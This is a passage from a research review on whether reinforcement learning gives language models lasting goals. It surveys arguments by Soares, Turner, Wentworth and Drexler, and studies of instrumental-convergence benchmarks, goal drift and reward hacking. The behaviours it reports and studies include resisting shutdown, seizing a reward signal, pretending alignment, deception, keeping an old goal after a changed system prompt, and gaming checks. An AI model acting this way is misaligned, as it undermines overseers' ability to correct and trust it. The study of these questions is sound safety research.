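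Evidence that a model has a lasting goal therefore consists of the model finding new means when the old ones are blocked and pursuing the same goal in very different settings. Even then, the behaviour may serve a different goal from the one it suggests. A model whose goal was high marks would check its work in both mathematics and law, as would one whose goal was correct answers, but it might stop once it could detect that nobody was marking.

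### The argument in four premises

The argument from transfer to lasting goals combines claims that different writers have made separately:

1. Training on mathematics and code improves performance on unrelated tasks.
2. The best explanation is that the training builds one general problem-solving ability.
3. That ability works by choosing steps for their results.
4. Whatever works by choosing steps for their results carries objectives from context to context.

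If all the premises held, a model trained on mathematics and code would acquire lasting goals. Premise 1 is true of some tasks and some starting models. Premise 2 is weak, since gains cluster in certain domains and broad scores can come from broad training. But a model might gain a general ability from pre-training or from some future method, so the last two premises are still worth testing against such a model.

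The fullest defence of them comes from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Soares (2023) observes that the models of the time did badly at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering, and showed little sign of wanting anything. He claims that these are "more-or-less the same fact".

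Soares argues that a long task in the real world keeps producing surprises, and that a system that switches to a new target at each obstacle won't reach its original one. Whatever succeeds must therefore keep turning back towards some particular outcome, which he calls wanting "in the behaviorist sense". A chess program already does this in a small way, because it steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent moves. Soares makes no claim about feelings or inner states. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

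Soares also claims, with less argument as he admits, that the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one it was trained on. Our ancestors' wants, such as good meals and admiring friends, led to reproductive success. The invention of birth control showed that humans had not been trying to maximise their descendants, though early humans might have seemed to be doing so. He expects trained AI systems to end up with a similar mix of aims that merely went along with success in training. Such a system would try to get around an attempt to shut it down, as it would any other obstacle.

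This version goes straight from competence at long tasks to premises 3 and 4. It does not depend on transfer from mathematics, so it would apply equally to a system that had practised only long tasks.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case at greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their chapter on how AIs learn to want things argues that wanting is an effective way to get things done, so training for success produces systems that behave as if they want things. According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), the book's main conclusion is that, by default, people will lose control of superhuman AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who say critics accuse their own work of endangering the world, nevertheless call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

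A common complaint is that describing AI systems as having goals is a figure of speech. Computational Complexity (2025), a computer-science blog, objects that treating computational systems as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". The complaint largely doesn't apply to Soares's definition of wanting, which refers only to which outcomes a system brings about and how reliably. But because the definition leaves out mechanism, it can't settle whether a goal will last, which depends on whether the target is in the system's prompt or in its parameters. A system can "want" something in his sense in either case.

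### Whether reward becomes the aim

According to premise 3, the ability works by choosing steps for their results. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, the obvious candidate for that result is reward, because it is the same in every domain and training increases it. If the model had learned to aim at reward, it would already have a lasting objective.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects this inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. He argues that training won't generally produce one, because a reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person eats pizza with friends and enjoys it, the brain strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the brain's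 reward system unless the person was having them at the time.

Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. The presses strengthen its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes its behaviour. It could seize the button, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because the presses never reinforced thoughts about getting the button pressed. An agent that cared about clean floors would have a reason not to, since pressing the button repeatedly would turn it into an agent that no longer cleaned.

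Turner disputes the usual reply that, because training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, the survivors must be seeking it. He points out that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce creatures that aim at it. He adds that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red things. By the same reasoning, RLVR selects equally for solving the problem and matching the answer key, as long as the key is correct.

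Turner also considers theorems that guarantee a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. If they applied to real agents, he says, the existence of an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world would mean that everyone's brain would drive them to seek it out. The theorems require the learner to try everything, which no real agent does.

His argument covers policy-gradient methods, including GRPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. This objection matters most for systems that plan by predicting future reward, which RLVR as used in this research does not do.

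Two weaknesses apply more directly to language models. The first, which Turner mentioned in 2022, is that when training is broad, a habit of thinking about reward might be reinforced on every task, while each specialised skill is reinforced only on its own tasks. With ten domains of 5,000 problems each, a trick that helps only in geometry can be reinforced on 5,000 problems, but the habit of asking what the grader will accept could be reinforced on all 50,000. The same is true of checking one's work or restating the question, so breadth favours general strategies as a class and gives no special advantage to aiming at reward. Still, this is the most direct route from transfer to a standing objective, because it uses the same mechanism that spreads strategies across domains.

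The second weakness involves pre-training, which led Turner to withdraw one of his arguments in a later post on his website. He had reasoned that an agent would have to start aiming at reward early in training, before it knows what reward is. But before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already processed a great deal of text about rewards and about clever AIs that pursue them, so reinforcement could strengthen reward-related thoughts from the start. He also now thinks it would be fairly easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, even just by telling it to.

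Even so, he predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimizer spontaneously. He would be wrong if a model chose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without having been told or shown how to seek reward, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. Hard-coding a test's expected outputs doesn't count, because the model has then found an unintended solution and may not be pursuing reward.

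Turner's point removes the default candidate for a lasting objective, but he still expects trained agents to have values. The robot in his example ends up caring about rubbish in a broad range of situations. He and Soares both use evolution to argue that a trained system won't aim at what it was selected for, and Soares takes this as a reason to fear whatever it aims at instead. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, points out that an AI might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values. Control of the button would then be an instrumental goal, a subgoal that helps with many different final aims, and the AI could have it without caring about reward.

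### Search that takes its goal as an input

A navigation program chooses every turn for its result. It finds routes to a hospital or a beach equally well, and it doesn't keep the old destination when the driver enters a new one. It fits premise 3 but contradicts premise 4. The word "carries" in premise 4 conflates the claim that the system can pursue an objective in any context with the claim that it pursues the same objective in every context. A general ability implies the first claim, but the second needs a further reason.

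John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, based a proposal on this separation. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) supposes that a capable network contains a general search process, which can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for achieving it. If researchers could find that process and the network's own representation of a suitable target, such as what the user intends, they could connect the two directly. He calls this retargeting the search. It would prevent a trained system from ending up with a different aim from the one its developers trained for, although the developers would still have to choose a safe target.

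He uses people as an example, listing some of the things one man had to do in his job over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas and preparing April Fools' jokes. The man used the same problem-solving ability for all of them, but he was not still trying to solve the housing problem when he prepared the jokes.

Critics commenting on his post doubt that trained networks contain such a process. A system with limited computing power cannot search through all possible plans, so it must rely mostly on heuristics that suggest good ones, and these may be tied to one goal. For example, the chess engine Stockfish could in principle use its search to pursue any aim on the board, but its heuristics and tables of solved endgames are designed for winning. Making it keep as many pawns as possible would require rebuilding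 most of that knowledge.

Wentworth replies that many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance between two points is a useful guide whatever the start and finish, and a solver can compute it automatically by ignoring the walls. For current language models, the evidence on transfer favours the critics, because the string-function model fell back on guessing, which does not look like a general search process that could be given a new goal.

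Either answer weakens the argument. If a model's competence comes from a general search process, the goal can be an input, so changing the prompt should change the goal. If it comes from heuristics tied to particular goals, the competence is less general than premise 2 requires. The argument could avoid this problem if the heuristics were tied to a goal so broad, such as getting approval, that it is relevant nearly everywhere.

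The critics also point out that a search process often calls itself, for example when a plan to move house requires a plan to hire a van. Wentworth explains that he would retarget only the outermost call, which no other search has set up, and leave the inner ones free to pursue whatever subproblems arise. This bears on premise 4 because a standing objective could go unnoticed in the outermost call. A language model might treat the user's request as an inner call and solve it faithfully because that helps with some outer aim. Its behaviour would change with each prompt, as if it had only task goals, until a request conflicted with the outer aim.

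A search process could take its goal from the prompt, but that doesn't show that a given model's does. *Searching for Goals* tested the idea on a small game-playing agent trained with reinforcement learning in a toy world. It found goal-dependent reflexes that the researchers could partly redirect, but no long-range, goal-directed reasoning to retarget. This result is weak evidence about language models, and experiments on those have mostly varied the prompt or the training instead of rewiring the network.

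### Competence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that researchers were wrong to model advanced AI as a single agent resembling an idealised human decision-maker, and should have started from what AI systems do, which is perform tasks as services. He argues that a large enough collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, would amount to general intelligence. Agents would be one class of product among many, and the collection would not need an overall aim.

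Drexler uses translation as his main example. Broad knowledge of the world helps a translator, since a sentence about a trial or a football match is easier to translate for someone who knows how trials and football work. The task is still bounded, because the translator only has to produce a text with the same meaning as the original. Drexler concludes that people can limit what a system tries to do without limiting what it knows, and that human-like abilities do not imply human-like goals. He extends this to open-ended training, which can develop skills that developers then use for bounded tasks.

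He accepts that some behaviour might look goal-directed, since systems could develop tendencies to acquire resources or avoid interruption. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and denies that a system with them is equivalent to an agent with a will. In the terms above, a tropism is a disposition, so the system would be expected not to find new means when someone blocked the old ones.

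Drexler's newsletter *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) applies the argument to language models. They show what he calls responsive agency, applying intelligence to a task when someone prompts them or gives them a role. They gained their abilities by being optimised to perform tasks, whereas living things were selected to survive on their own and so acquired a drive to survive. In his newsletter *Import AI 441* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with having foreseen before ChatGPT that the first powerful AI would be a set of interacting services instead of one inscrutable independent agent.

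Drexler shows that general competence doesn't require an agent with its own aims, which defeats premise 4 as a universal claim. Developers may still not build AI this way, because they have strong commercial reasons to sell systems that run whole projects with little supervision. Drexler also says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

Current systems also use one network with one set of parameters for translation, contract review and database work, rather than a separate specialist for each. If training left a standing objective in those parameters, it would be present in every service the network provides, however narrowly each prompt described the job. The user's request sets the bounds of the task, but this does not establish that the network's aims are bounded. Drexler's view therefore also requires that training for bounded tasks produces bounded aims,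 which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Whether persistence within a task amounts to a standing objective

Defenders of premise 4 can reply to Turner, Wentworth and Drexler that these alternatives work only for short tasks. They can argue that projects lasting weeks reward systems that push past obstacles, so developers who train on longer tasks will get systems that hold on to their targets, whether or not the developers want such systems. A simple calculation shows that the first half of this reply is sound.

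Suppose a task has n steps. At each step there is a chance q of an obstacle, and after an obstacle the model returns to its target with probability r. If it fails to return even once, it fails the task. Then

success rate = (1 − q × (1 − r))^n

With an obstacle at one step in ten (q = 0.1), the success rates are:

| Number of steps | r = 0.50 | r = 0.90 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
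| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

If half of a model's attempts are half-hearted (r = 0.50) and half are persistent (r = 0.90), the persistent attempts supply 60% of the successes on ten-step tasks and 98% on 100-step tasks. On the longer tasks, nearly all of the reinforcement therefore goes to persistence.

But the formula doesn't cover what the model does after the task ends. In RLVR, each problem starts afresh with its own target. If the targets vary, a model that kept returning to the previous one would fail the current task and lose reward. Long and varied tasks therefore reinforce a tendency to return to whatever the prompt has asked for. This disposition can be very general without giving the model an aim that lasts from one prompt to the next.

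*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* treats persistence as one of several skills, alongside dexterity and adaptability, that might underlie success at long tasks, and measures it with simple generated tests. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. We would expect this kind of link between a toy task and a quite different one if persistence attaches to whatever target the task supplies.

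Soares's definition of wanting does not distinguish these cases. A language model that fixes a bug despite several obstacles wants the bug fixed, in his sense, for as long as the task lasts. If the next user asks it to plant a bug for a training exercise and it overcomes just as many obstacles to do so, it then wants the bug planted. The chess program wants checkmate in every game and nothing anywhere else, which is a contextual preference. Critics of his post similarly argue that a system that answers "which action would best achieve X?" can usually answer the same question about Y, so its users control what it pursues by changing the question. Arguments about losing control of AI depend on the AI having a want that people can't change in this way.

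Soares argues that building a system that only answers questions doesn't remove the danger, because nobody can write out a complete plan for a long and uncertain project in advance. A plan for 50 experiments with two possible outcomes each would have about 10^15 branches (2^50), and a surprising result may call for a new way of thinking about the problem. Something therefore has to keep reasoning as the results come in, and he thinks people should worry about that reasoner. His critics reply that people can ask the system again after every result, and that a system trained on how good each hour's work looks to a supervisor needn't care how the project ends. RLVR, the training method that produced transfer, rewards only the final outcome rather than each hour's work, so it lacks that safeguard, which supports Soares's argument on this point.

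His claim that the target may differ from the intended one also holds after the calculation. Varied training discourages aims that interfere with the current task, but not aims that fit all the tasks equally well, such as finishing, getting approval or obtaining reward. A model with one of these aims would behave exactly like a model that does what it is asked, until a task arose in which the aim and the request called for different actions. This claim is narrower than premise 4 because it means only that a standing objective could survive training unnoticed, and it gives no reason to think that competence produces one.

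In a review published with Soares's post, the researcher Steven Byrnes accepts its main insight, that the ability to pursue long projects and the appearance of wanting are two descriptions of the same property, but he denies that doom follows from it. An AI might want both to complete a project and to act with integrity, and the second want could prevail when they conflict, as it can in people. Developers might design an AI's wants so that turning on its supervisors never looks attractive to it. Or people might keep humans in the loop and not build systems that run long projects alone. Byrnes thinks each of these approaches faces plenty of challenges.

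A task goal can also cause some of the harm that Soares fears. If someone tries to switch off a model halfway through a project, the interruption is an obstacle to the task, and a strong enough habit of overcoming obstacles could lead the model to resist. The resistance would end with the project, but that is less reassuring as projects get longer, because an agent that spends a month on email, purchasing and code pursues one aim across unrelated contexts throughout. The practical difference between a task goal and a lasting goal is then whether the agent accepts a changed instruction in the second week.

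## Tests for lasting goals in models trained by reinforcement learning

To show that RLVR had given a model a lasting goal, a researcher would need to find the model pursuing the same goal in unrelated settings. The prompts could not mention that goal, because otherwise the model may only be doing what its user wants. The goal would also have to be stronger after RLVR than before it, since the model could have picked it up in pre-training.

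None of the studies below meets all of these conditions. The only one that compares checkpoints from before and after RLVR gives the models a goal in the prompt. The only one that lets models choose their own goals does not test earlier checkpoints.

### Sixteen checkpoints of one model

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) compares models before and after RLVR. Instrumental convergence is the claim that capable agents tend to adopt the same instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown, gathering resources and resisting oversight. If RLVR makes a model more like such an agent, its answers should show more of these tendencies as training goes on.

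The test was InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written scenarios in six categories of model behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share its developers' aims, and deception. In one scenario, the model is helping to organise a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for its planned actions, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". In another, the model manages a five-day project and a team member falls ill on the first day. The model has to write a progress report for a boss who may replace it if he thinks the project will fail.

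These prompts supply the aim, and some of them hint at the misbehaviour. A high score therefore shows that a model will describe bad ways to achieve an aim it was given, which a model with only task goals could also do. Alparslan and colleagues say that a positive score doesn't establish an internal goal. The answers are also only written plans, and a model might not carry out a deception it describes, or might carry out one it didn't describe.

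Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 released checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family: one after SFT, one after preference training, 13 during RLVR and the finished model. Each checkpoint answered the same 76 scenarios, always choosing the most probable next token, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. GPT-4o then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for the behaviour in question. The instrumental rate is the share of answers that scored at least 0.5, so one scenario changes it by 1.3 percentage points.

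| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate, % | 95% interval | Answers GPT-4o did not flag, % | Agreement with second judge, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0 | 15.8 to 35.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| After preference training | 38.2 | 27.6 to 48.7 | 61.8 | 64.5 |
| RLVR step 50 | 38.2 | 27.6 to 50.0 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Step 75 | 40.8 | 28.9 to 51.3 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| Step 100 | 36.8 | 26.3 to 48.7 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
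| Step 125 | 35.5 | 25.0 to 46.1 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Step 175 | 34.2 | 23.7 to 44.7 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Step 200 | 46.1 | 34.2 to 57.9 | 53.9 | 55.3 |
| Step 275 | 38.2 | 27.6 to 48.7 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Step 350 | 36.8 | 26.3 to 47.4 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Step 450 | 35.5 | 25.0 to 46.1 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Step 600 | 31.6 | 22.4 to 43.4 | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Step 800 | 22.4 | 13.2 to 31.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Step 1,050 | 18.4 | 10.5 to 27.6 | 81.6 | 80.3 |
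| Step 1,375 | 17.1 | 9.2 to 25.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| Finished model | 11.8 | 5.3 to 19.7 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the rate rises during preference training and early RLVR, then falls below its starting value. The evidence is stronger for the fall than for a rise during RLVR. RLVR should be compared with the preference-trained model it started from, which already scored 38.2%. The nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%. The peak at step 200 looks like noise, since it is nine scenarios above the checkpoint before it and six above the one after. On this reading, preference training raised the rate, the first 450 steps of RLVR left it roughly unchanged, and the rest of RLVR cut it from 27 scenarios to 9.

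A paired t-test and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test compared the finished model's scores with the SFT model's. The p-values are 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in the text. Both tests are one-sided, checking only for a reduction, and two-sided p-values would be about twice as large. GPT-4o flagged 13 scenarios for the SFT model but not the finished model, and three for the finished model but not the SFT model. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

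The researchers also fit a line that bends at step 200 and report a significant decline after the bend. This result adds little, because they placed the bend at the highest rate they had observed. The printed coefficients also imply a rate of about 20% at step 200, less than half the observed rate.

The 32-billion-parameter version's rate fell from 35.5% (27 scenarios) after SFT to 22.4% (17 scenarios) at the end. The intervals overlap (25% to 46% and 13% to 33%), and Alparslan and colleagues tested no checkpoints in between.

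### Whether the wording or the judge explains the fall

Some scenarios sound ominous and others benign, so the benchmark might measure reactions to tone. Alparslan and colleagues labelled each scenario by whether it sounded harmful (41 of 76), served a social good (37) and presented people as an obstacle (44). A linear regression on these labels and their combinations explained 15% of the variation in scores. The effect of harmful wording was small, ranging from −0.03 to +0.02 across checkpoints on the 0-to-1 scale.

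They then tried to remove the effect of tone using iterative null-space projection. They represented each scenario as a list of its 16 scores and trained a linear classifier to predict from this list whether the scenario sounds harmful. They deleted the direction in the data that the classifier relied on, then trained another classifier on what was left. After four rounds, the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 75% to 51%, no better than guessing. The average score at every checkpoint was unchanged to three decimal places, which they take as evidence that tone doesn't drive the fall in average score.

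That result is suspiciously exact, and the check may have been unable to detect an effect of tone. If a researcher subtracts each checkpoint's average before deleting anything and adds it back afterwards, the averages cannot change, whatever effect tone has. A stronger reason to discount tone is that every checkpoint answered the same scenarios, so wording can matter only if training changed how the model reacts to it. Training might have done so, for example by making the model quicker to recognise an ominous scenario as a test.

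The judge is a bigger problem. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rescored all the answers, and Alparslan and colleagues report that it agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of them on average, 55% at the peak and 88% for the finished model. They take the last figure as a sign that the final answers are easier to classify. But the last two columns of the table are identical at ten of the 16 checkpoints and within four points of each other at the rest. The average gap between the two judges' scores also matches GPT-4o's average score, at 0.303 after SFT and 0.224 at the end.

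Both patterns are what we would see if Gemini had scored nearly every answer close to zero, perhaps because it found almost no instrumental behaviour at any stage, or because its scores were missing and counted as zeros. Agreement would then rise toward the end because GPT-4o flags fewer answers. The trajectory depends entirely on GPT-4o's judgement, and Gemini's scores do not support even its direction. Human graders could settle this with little effort, since there are only 1,216 answers.

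The 1,024-token limit may also have affected the results, since the Olmo 3 models' answers during reinforcement learning averaged about ten times that length. Answers to these scenarios are probably shorter than answers to competition problems, but if the limit cut many of them off mid-reasoning, GPT-4o was scoring incomplete reasoning instead of a decision. RLVR could then lower the rate just by making the model spend longer restating the problem before it considers what to do.

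### What the reinforcement learning data contained

Even a genuine fall might not be due to training on mathematics and code. Ettinger and colleagues list 30,186 reinforcement learning prompts in mathematics, 23,110 in code, 30,186 in instruction-following and 21,387 in general chat, so almost half of the prompts were in neither mathematics nor code. The chat prompts included real users' ambiguous requests and political debates, and the language model Qwen3 32B graded the answers. Such a grader would probably mark down an answer that proposed misleading a colleague, so the chat rewards alone might explain the fall.

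The 7-billion-parameter model had about 90,000 safety prompts in SFT and 12,000 in preference training, but the reinforcement learning data had no separate category for them. Both measures still improved during reinforcement learning: the score on the developers' own safety tests rose from 67.7 to 70.7, and the instrumental rate fell. During preference training, the safety score improved by two points but the instrumental rate worsened, rising by 13.

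Alparslan and colleagues plausibly suggest that checking mathematics answers with a program gives a model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown. Their other suggestion, that the drift penalty keeps behaviour within bounds, doesn't apply to the reinforcement learning stage because the Olmo team dropped the penalty there. Researchers could test the first explanation by putting the 76 scenarios to models trained by RLVR on mathematics alone.

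### Looking for a goal inside the network

Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a model lacks a goal or has it and pursues it badly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues therefore compared a model's actions with its internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, move through mazes on a square grid, one step at a time. The prompt showed the whole grid and told the model to reach a marked square. A standard search algorithm found the best moves for comparison.

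The model chose worse moves as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so it could evidently adopt a subgoal when the task needed one.

In the more revealing test, Arghal and colleagues kept the key but removed the door. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71% compared with 76%). They suspect this is because the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

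The model kept collecting keys even though the prompt didn't ask for them and collecting them didn't help. This is a good example of a trained-in tendency that resembles an aim. But it showed up only where there were keys to collect, so it is consistent with a habit or a preference confined to games. Nobody has tested whether the same model also collects useless things when it edits a spreadsheet.

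The researchers trained small networks, called probes, to predict from the model's hidden states what each square of the grid contained. The best probes were right for about 70% to 76% of squares and usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map the probes decoded. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

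The moves fit the real grid better (87%) than they fit the decoded maps, though, so the maps are imperfect. The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by copying in hidden states from a version of the grid with the goal in a different place. This worked only when they copied all the layers at once, so they have not shown that the decoded representation causes the moves.

After the model had written its chain of thought, the map became harder to decode from its hidden states (accuracy fell from 75% to 60%) and the next move became easier to decode (accuracy rose from 42% to 66%). The hidden states appear to hold whatever the current step requires. The prompt supplied the goal, and the model's representation of it faded as the decision approached, as expected of a task goal. The study has no checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show what RLVR contributed.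 Its method would work well for testing lasting goals if researchers could train probes to find an aim that no prompt had mentioned.

### When the context changes the goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well models keep to a goal assigned in the prompt. Each model managed a simulated investment fund with an instruction either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Over the following trading quarters, it received news and emails that pushed it towards the other goal, such as a pension trustee's complaint about returns, but never a direct order to change its goal.

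The measure of drift was the drop in the share of the budget that went to suitable stocks. If a model invests 80% of its budget in low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2.

All four models, which date from 2024, drifted. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. Arike and colleagues can't tell whether the difference between the two goals reflects a preference for the environment or differences between the messages. They noticed that messages worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm. Developers train these qualities into their models, so this hints that trained dispositions persist even when a model is assigned a goal.

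In another version, the model first had to pursue profit as a temporary means and then return to cutting emissions. This tests whether a subgoal becomes an end in itself, which is one way a lasting goal could form. Models drifted more after longer profit phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Models more often failed to sell their old stocks than bought new unsuitable ones.

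Two further experiments suggest that the subgoal had not really taken hold. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, drift mostly disappeared, so the length of the context was not the main cause. When they kept the users' messages and replaced the model's own replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. The models seem to have been copying the pattern of their earlier answers. (Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.)

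In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original pressure, these models barely drifted over 30 quarters. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, and gave the transcript to the newer models. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned first usually recognised the right goal, but some still failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift.

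One experiment resembles the case of an agent that refuses a changed instruction. After each model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the conversation, to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a chain of thought kept pursuing profit. With a chain of thought, Claude switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

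These results are better evidence that models take their goals from context, sometimes from the wrong part of it, than that they have goals of their own. Continuing to pursue the old goal looks like having a lasting objective, but the model could still see 15 quarters of its own profit-seeking in the transcript, and the goal would disappear in a new conversation.

Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation in which the prompt told the model to prioritise insured patients over uninsured ones, while critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models followed the instruction, though their behaviour varied more than in the trading task. A firm goal of protecting patients should have made them less likely to comply. The models may have recognised the simulation and given the deaths less weight, since in some transcripts from the trading experiments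 a model remarked that it was probably in a test.

Neither study compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The newer models' resistance to pressure fits the earlier argument that training on longer tasks reinforces returning to whatever the prompt asked for, but developers also changed many other things between 2024 and 2025.

### Which goals models choose for themselves

The remaining gap is a test whose prompt leaves the aim open. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which the player chooses one of six potions, guesses its recipe of two or four ingredients, and learns whether the guess was right. Each player made 144 free choices. Some recipes helped in working out others, and the game ended with a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones. The study compared 175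 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments.

People tended to explore, learn several recipes and then rehearse them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B mostly found a recipe that worked and kept making it. These two models succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse on the surprise test. GPT-5, Qwen3 and Claude tended to choose the easy two-ingredient potions. Several models favoured the first potion on the list, while Qwen3 favoured later ones. Gemini came closest to the human pattern, though its runs varied less than people did. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or telling the model to act as a human participant, changed little.

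The patterns also mostly held when the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words, and when they used a different game. This study comes closest to meeting the first two conditions, because the prompt assigned no particular potion and the behaviour carried over to several versions. But the versions are very similar, so the results do not show that a model that repeats easy potions and somersaults would also seek easy successes when booking a hotel.

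The behaviour also has several possible explanations. The model might have a lasting aim of getting positive feedback, as the argument about reward would predict. It might have a habit of repeating whatever worked earlier in the conversation, as in the trading experiments. Or it might simply assume that the point of a potion game is to make potions. A researcher could start to separate these explanations by telling the model that feedback no longer counts, or by letting it choose between an easy success and an interesting problem. A preference for the first item on a list, by contrast, is plainly a disposition with no aim behind it.

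Instrumental convergence concerns subgoals, so it doesn't directly predict these choices of potion. Still, the differences between the models are weak evidence against the idea that broad competence brings a common set of preferences. The study includes no base models, so the choices could come from pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### What a null result leaves open

None of these experiments found that RLVR had created a standing objective. The Olmo results even suggest the opposite, since the instrumental rate fell as training continued. But they are a weak test of whether greater competence brings lasting goals, because reinforcement learning improved the 7-billion-parameter model only modestly. Between the preference-trained model and the one trained further with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems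 and from 60.6% to 66.5% on logic grids, but fell from 74.6% to 71.6% on AIME 2024.

The comparison between sizes is less reassuring, because the 32-billion-parameter model had a higher instrumental rate than the smaller one both after SFT (35.5% compared with 25.0%) and at the end (22.4% compared with 11.8%). The argument from competence implies a difference in this direction. The gap at the end could easily be due to chance, since there were only 76 scenarios, or the larger model might just write more elaborate plans.

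Small benchmarks also miss rare behaviour. If a model acted on a hidden aim in one conversation out of 1,000, a test with 76 scenarios would have about a 7% chance of catching it (1 − 0.999^76). A 95% chance would take roughly 3,000 scenarios. The six categories in InstrumentalEval would also miss an aim such as winning approval, which could influence all of a model's work without involving shutdown or hacking.

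The rate might also fall because the model still has an aim but has become less likely to express it. Alparslan and colleagues raise this possibility about the scenarios on pretending to be aligned, where a model that reasoned about deception less openly would get the same lower score as one that had stopped deceiving. They suggest examining the network's internals at the checkpoints where the rate changes. The grid-world probes could be a starting point, although the researchers who used them already knew what the goal was.

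Finally, Soares's argument is about long projects, but the Olmo models trained on problems that end with a single answer. Finding no lasting goal in them is weak evidence about agents that train on projects lasting days or weeks.

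## Whether the habit of exploiting the reward carries over

The studies of checkpoints, mazes and potion games found no lasting goal that RLVR had created. Reinforcement learning can still spread something other than skill, and the best-documented example is reward hacking. After reasoning training, models more often take shortcuts that satisfy a check but defeat its purpose, including on tasks unlike those they trained on. Some authors call this specification gaming, especially when it happens in use rather than in training. It matters to the question of goals because a model that habitually takes such shortcuts and a model that aims for high scores would behave alike on many tasks.

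### Four models before and after reasoning training

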